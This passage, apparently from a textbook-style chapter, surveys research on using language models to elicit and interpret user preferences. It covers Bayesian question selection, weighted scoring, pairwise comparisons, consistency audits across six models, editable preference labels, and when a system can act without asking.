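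The user never mentioned 0.8 or one in a hundred. The language model converted her words into numbers, as equal spacing and the AHP do, but without a formula a designer could inspect.

### Probabilities, weights and comparisons

PEBOL, a program that recommends films, restaurants and recipes, uses one language model to write yes-or-no questions and a smaller one to interpret the answers. Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, explain how it works. Suppose a user says she is interested in films with patriotic themes. For every film, the smaller model estimates the probability $w$ that the film's description implies "patriotic". After $T$ answers, the film's estimated utility is

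$$\frac{1 + w_1 + \dots + w_T}{2 + T}.$$

Every film starts at 0.5. If $w$ is 0.9 for a war film and 0.2 for a cartoon, the first answer moves the war film to 0.63 and the cartoon to 0.40. The program then picks a film that looks promising or that it is still uncertain about, and the language model writes the next question about a feature of that film.

The probability $w$ measures how well a film fits a phrase, not how much the user cares about it. Someone who mildly likes patriotic films and someone who watches nothing else would both answer "yes", and PEBOL would update its estimates the same way for both.

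Austin and his co-authors tested PEBOL on simulated users, each played by a language model that liked exactly one of 100 items. After ten questions, each recommendation list scored 1 divided by the liked item's position, or 0 if the item wasn't in the top ten. PEBOL averaged 0.27 for restaurants, while the better of two language models that ran the whole conversation alone averaged 0.17. The gap was much smaller for films (0.18 against 0.15) and recipes (0.17 against 0.16). Because each user liked only one item, the test doesn't measure how well PEBOL handles preferences of different strengths.

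Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, ask the user only for a written description of what she wants. In one version of their system, LISTEN-U, the language model assigns each attribute a weight. The program scores every option by a weighted sum and shows the model the highest-scoring one, and the model revises the weights. In the other version, LISTEN-T, the model picks the best option from each of several random batches and then chooses among those picks.

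LISTEN-U produces cardinal information, but only for preferences that a weighted sum can represent. A shopper with a strict budget of $100 may hardly care whether headphones cost $80 or $99 but refuse to pay $101. A single weight on price cannot express this preference. When Jovine and colleagues removed such limits from a description of headphones, LISTEN-U's choices improved markedly, while LISTEN-T's stayed about as good as before.

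LISTEN-T doesn't need a weighted sum, but it can miss the best option because that option may never appear in a batch. One test problem had 4,938 possible timetables for university exams. With 24 batches of 32, any given timetable had only about a 15% chance of appearing in at least one batch.

Jovine and colleagues judged each choice against the ranking of the person who wrote the description. They also asked other people to choose from the same description. The best of these people did very well, but many picked options that weren't on the writer's list of favourites. The evidence is limited, with only four attempts per problem, but it suggests that a description can leave much of what the writer prefers unclear, even to a human reader.

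Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, use a language model to produce comparisons. Their system is for problems such as designing a car body, where each test yields several measurements and an engineer has to judge the results. The engineer might comment that the car is now light enough and that the next designs should protect the passenger better. The language model goes through pairs of earlier results and labels the one the engineer would prefer. A statistical model then looks for a utility function $g$ that explains the labels, assuming that the engineer prefers result $y$ to result $y'$ with probability

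$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lambda$ measures how noisy the labels are. It also keeps track of how uncertain $g$ is and uses this to choose the next designs to test.

In simulations, a single comment per round could help more than 8 to 16 error-free comparisons or utilities, especially in the early rounds, because one comment can settle many comparisons. Kobalczyk and colleagues also had the language model score each result from 0 to 1, but comparisons worked better. With comparisons, the statistical model has to estimate the sizes of the differences. Whitfill and Slocum proved that comparisons alone can't always identify the best choice.

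The task was easier with simulated engineers than it would be with people. Each engineer was a language model given a description of its utility function, so it could state its preferences exactly. In the main experiments, the same model interpreted the comments. Two copies of one model probably use "slightly too heavy" in much the same way, but an engineer and a language model may not.

### Training a model to ask questions

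A system can also use a language model to find out what the user left out of her description. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained one to do this using written profiles of people's taste in films. One profile listed favourite genres, themes and directors, and ended with a limited interest in animated musicals.

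A large language model sorted the entries in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question about each. The researchers then deleted the entries one at a time, beginning with the most specific, and paired each shortened profile with the question about the entry just deleted. A smaller model learned to produce that question from the incomplete profile. With a new user it starts from an empty profile, so it asks about genres first and directors later.

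Montazeralghaem and colleagues report that the trained model recovered more of the profiles in conversations with simulated users. But completing a profile is a different goal from improving a decision. If every available film is a comedy, asking about genre fills in an entry but can't change the recommendation, so the answer has no value of information. The profiles also list what people like but not what they would give up for it.

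The researchers instructed the simulated user to reply "I don't know" whenever the profile contained no answer, and they took this reply to mean that the person had no preference. As with "I cannot say", a real user could have other reasons for giving it.

### Two ways to obtain the same dollar difference

A system that calculates with a language model's answers usually assumes that they all reflect one set of utilities, however the questions are worded. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested this assumption on six models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026). They wrote nine short descriptions of what someone wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. In one, a traveller wanted a low fare but would pay somewhat more for a much shorter trip.

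The researchers asked the models two types of question. The first asked for the most the person would pay for one item. The second named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally good. Suppose a model gives these answers, invented for illustration, to the first type of question:

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 8 hours | 5 hours |
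| Price | $300 | $400 |
| Most the traveller would pay | $350 | $480 |
| Value minus price | $50 | $80 |

By these answers, B is better by $30. If the model is asked to compare the two offers directly, its answer should therefore be that B could cost $30 more before the traveller became indifferent. If its answer is instead that B would have to be $20 cheaper, the two results differ by $50, and the first favours B while the second favours A.

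In general, if items $x$ and $y$ have prices $p$ and $q$, the two methods agree when

$$\text{price change} = [U(y)-q] - [U(x)-p],$$

where $U$ is the most the person would pay for the item. This assumes that an offer's utility is the item's dollar value minus its price. A traveller who can't spend more than $350 under any circumstances might not fit that assumption.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and compared the average answers so that random variation wouldn't look like inconsistency. In the joint test, they looked separately under each of the nine descriptions for the dollar values, one per item, that best fit all of a model's averages. They then estimated how much mismatch chance alone would produce. All six models failed. Five had more mismatch than chance could explain for all nine descriptions, and Qwen did for four.

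The researchers also compared the two methods directly on 48 pairs of offers:

| Model | Pairs with a detectable difference | Pairs with clearly opposite choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Even the best-fitting values missed Qwen's average answers about hotels by 45% of the typical price, more than for any other model, so its low figure doesn't mean it was the most consistent. Its answers probably varied more between repetitions, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

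Most disagreements didn't change the preferred offer. The last column counts only pairs for which the methods clearly favoured different offers, which excludes reversals that could be due to chance. For flights and apartments, the average mismatch in the joint test was 1.6 to 6.1% of the typical price. For hotels it was 19 to 45%, but the hotels ranged from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so many of the comparisons were extreme.

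Breaking a comparison into smaller steps didn't solve the problem. A system could compare an 8-hour flight with a 6-hour one, then the 6-hour flight with a 5-hour one, and add the two differences. The sum often differed from the result of comparing the 8-hour and 5-hour flights directly, though the two methods rarely favoured different offers. In a small extra test with four series of offers, GPT-OSS's average error rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen.

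Ford and colleagues collected no human answers. Their audit therefore can't show which method comes closer to what a person wants, or whether language models are less consistent than people, whose answers also depend on the type of question. The audit didn't include gambles either, so it can't show whether a model's rating of a late message would match its answer to a standard gamble.

These disagreements remain after averaging, so more repetitions wouldn't remove them. A designer can still use them by having the system calculate the choice both ways. In the flight example the results conflict, so the system should show the traveller both offers and ask which she prefers.

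### Labels that users can correct

Users can also check the model's interpretation themselves if the system presents it in words. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Before the experiments, a language model wrote reasons for choosing one option over another and condensed them into ten dimensions for the dilemmas and ten for the films, the latter including emotional depth and humour.

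Each participant made 20 choices. In one group, the system followed each choice with three guesses about the participant's preferences, each using one of five labels: *skip*, *not into*, *indifferent*, *like* or *love*. If someone chose a moving drama over a silly comedy, the system might guess that she loved emotional depth. She could change *love* to *indifferent* if she had picked the film for some other reason. A second group could only affirm or remove each guess, and a third group saw no guesses.

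The system then converted the labels into numbers. It had divided the values on each dimension into five bins, one per label, and it used the midpoint of the bin. Averaging these midpoints gave a first estimate $\bar\theta$ of how much the participant cared about each dimension. The final weights $\theta$ were those that minimized

$$-\sum_{t}\log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2.$$

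The first term is large when the weights make the participant's choices improbable, the second when the weights are large, and the third when the weights are far from the labels. If $\mu$ were 0, the labels would have no effect.

The researchers compared predictions that used this feedback with predictions from the choices alone. They also showed participants a summary of their preferences from each method and asked which was better:

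| Feedback | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films | Preference for the new summary, dilemmas | Preference for the new summary, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing labels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |
| Affirming or removing | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |

Accuracy is in percentage points. Preferences are averages on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the summary that used feedback. Every result is statistically significant except the 0.7-point drop.

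Editing labels therefore helped a little with both subjects. Feedback was most useful after only a few choices and became less so as participants made more. The midpoints may not have been the right numbers, however. Suppose the bin for "like" runs from 0.1 to 0.3 and the bin for "love" from 0.3 to 1. Their midpoints are 0.2 and 0.65, so "love" counts more than three times as much as "like" for every participant, whatever each person meant by the words.

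In the film study, users who could only affirm or remove guesses preferred the new summaries, although their feedback didn't make the predictions more accurate. They may have liked reading statements they had just approved. The comparison is inexact because participants saw summaries made with the original settings, while the researchers tuned the settings for the accuracy test after the sessions. Still, a user's approval of a summary is weak evidence that the system will choose well for her. Nunes similarly found that explanations raised people's confidence in a phone without improving the recommendation.

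### Descriptions that leave the choice open

Sometimes a description doesn't contain enough information for any interpretation to be correct. In the Wharton example, a student who only ranks courses A, B, C and D hasn't said whether she would rather take A and D or B and C.

Language models often answer questions about preferences even when the stated preferences don't determine an answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions, only some of which could be answered from the lists. The models did far worse on the unanswerable questions, and in several settings they almost never said that the information was insufficient.

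On questions like the one about courses, all four models nearly always favoured the set containing the single best item, even when that set had only one item and the other had twenty. For the student, they would presumably choose A and D. Most replies didn't mention that this was an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues also accepted answers that stated their assumption, the gap between settled and unsettled questions hardly changed.

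When the researchers offered "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer, the models recognized more of the questions that the stated preferences didn't settle. But in one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to choose that answer when the preferences did settle the question, so the added option made it more cautious but no better at telling the two cases apart.

A system doesn't need to resolve every uncertainty before it acts. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, published in October 2026, tested whether models could tell when missing information mattered. Let $\Gamma(p)$ be the set of acceptable actions if the user's full preferences are $p$. The system can act without asking if some action is acceptable under every $p$ that fits her description:

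$$\bigcap_{p}\Gamma(p) \neq \varnothing.$$

In the message example, if the user has given only her three labels, the choice between routes A and B depends on the utility $f$ of a late message, so the system should ask. If it can also use route C, the fast route with the slow one as a backup, C is best whatever $f$ is, so asking would only waste her time. If she demands guaranteed prompt delivery and no route offers it, more information about her preferences won't help, so the system should suggest which requirement to relax.

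Li and colleagues tested four models on 4,320 tasks, half of which called for action and half for a question or a change to the requirements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of them. Of its 321 mistakes, 303 were on tasks that called for action, so it failed on 14% of those tasks and fewer than 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its mistakes on tasks that called for action.

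Hosseini and colleagues found models that answered too readily, while Li and colleagues found models that intervened too readily. The difference may come partly from the prompts, because Li and colleagues listed asking a question among the possible responses. Three of their four models were also newer. A further experiment used 540 pairs of tasks, each with one task that called for action and one that didn't. GPT-6 Astra got both right in 76.7% of pairs, and in 98.3% when the researchers specified more exactly what a reply had to contain. Even the wording of the output instructions can therefore determine whether a system asks its user anything.

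Both tests used preferences for which a conventional program could calculate the right answer. A designer can therefore use the language model only to interpret the user's description, and a conventional program to check whether that interpretation determines the best route. From the user's remark that "the main thing is that it arrives", the model might infer that $f$ is between 0.55 and 0.95. The program would find that the best route changes at 0.6, and the system would ask a bound query at that probability. If the model had inferred a range from 0.7 to 0.95, the system would have chosen the slow route without asking, and a user whose $f$ was 0.5 would have had no chance to correct it.
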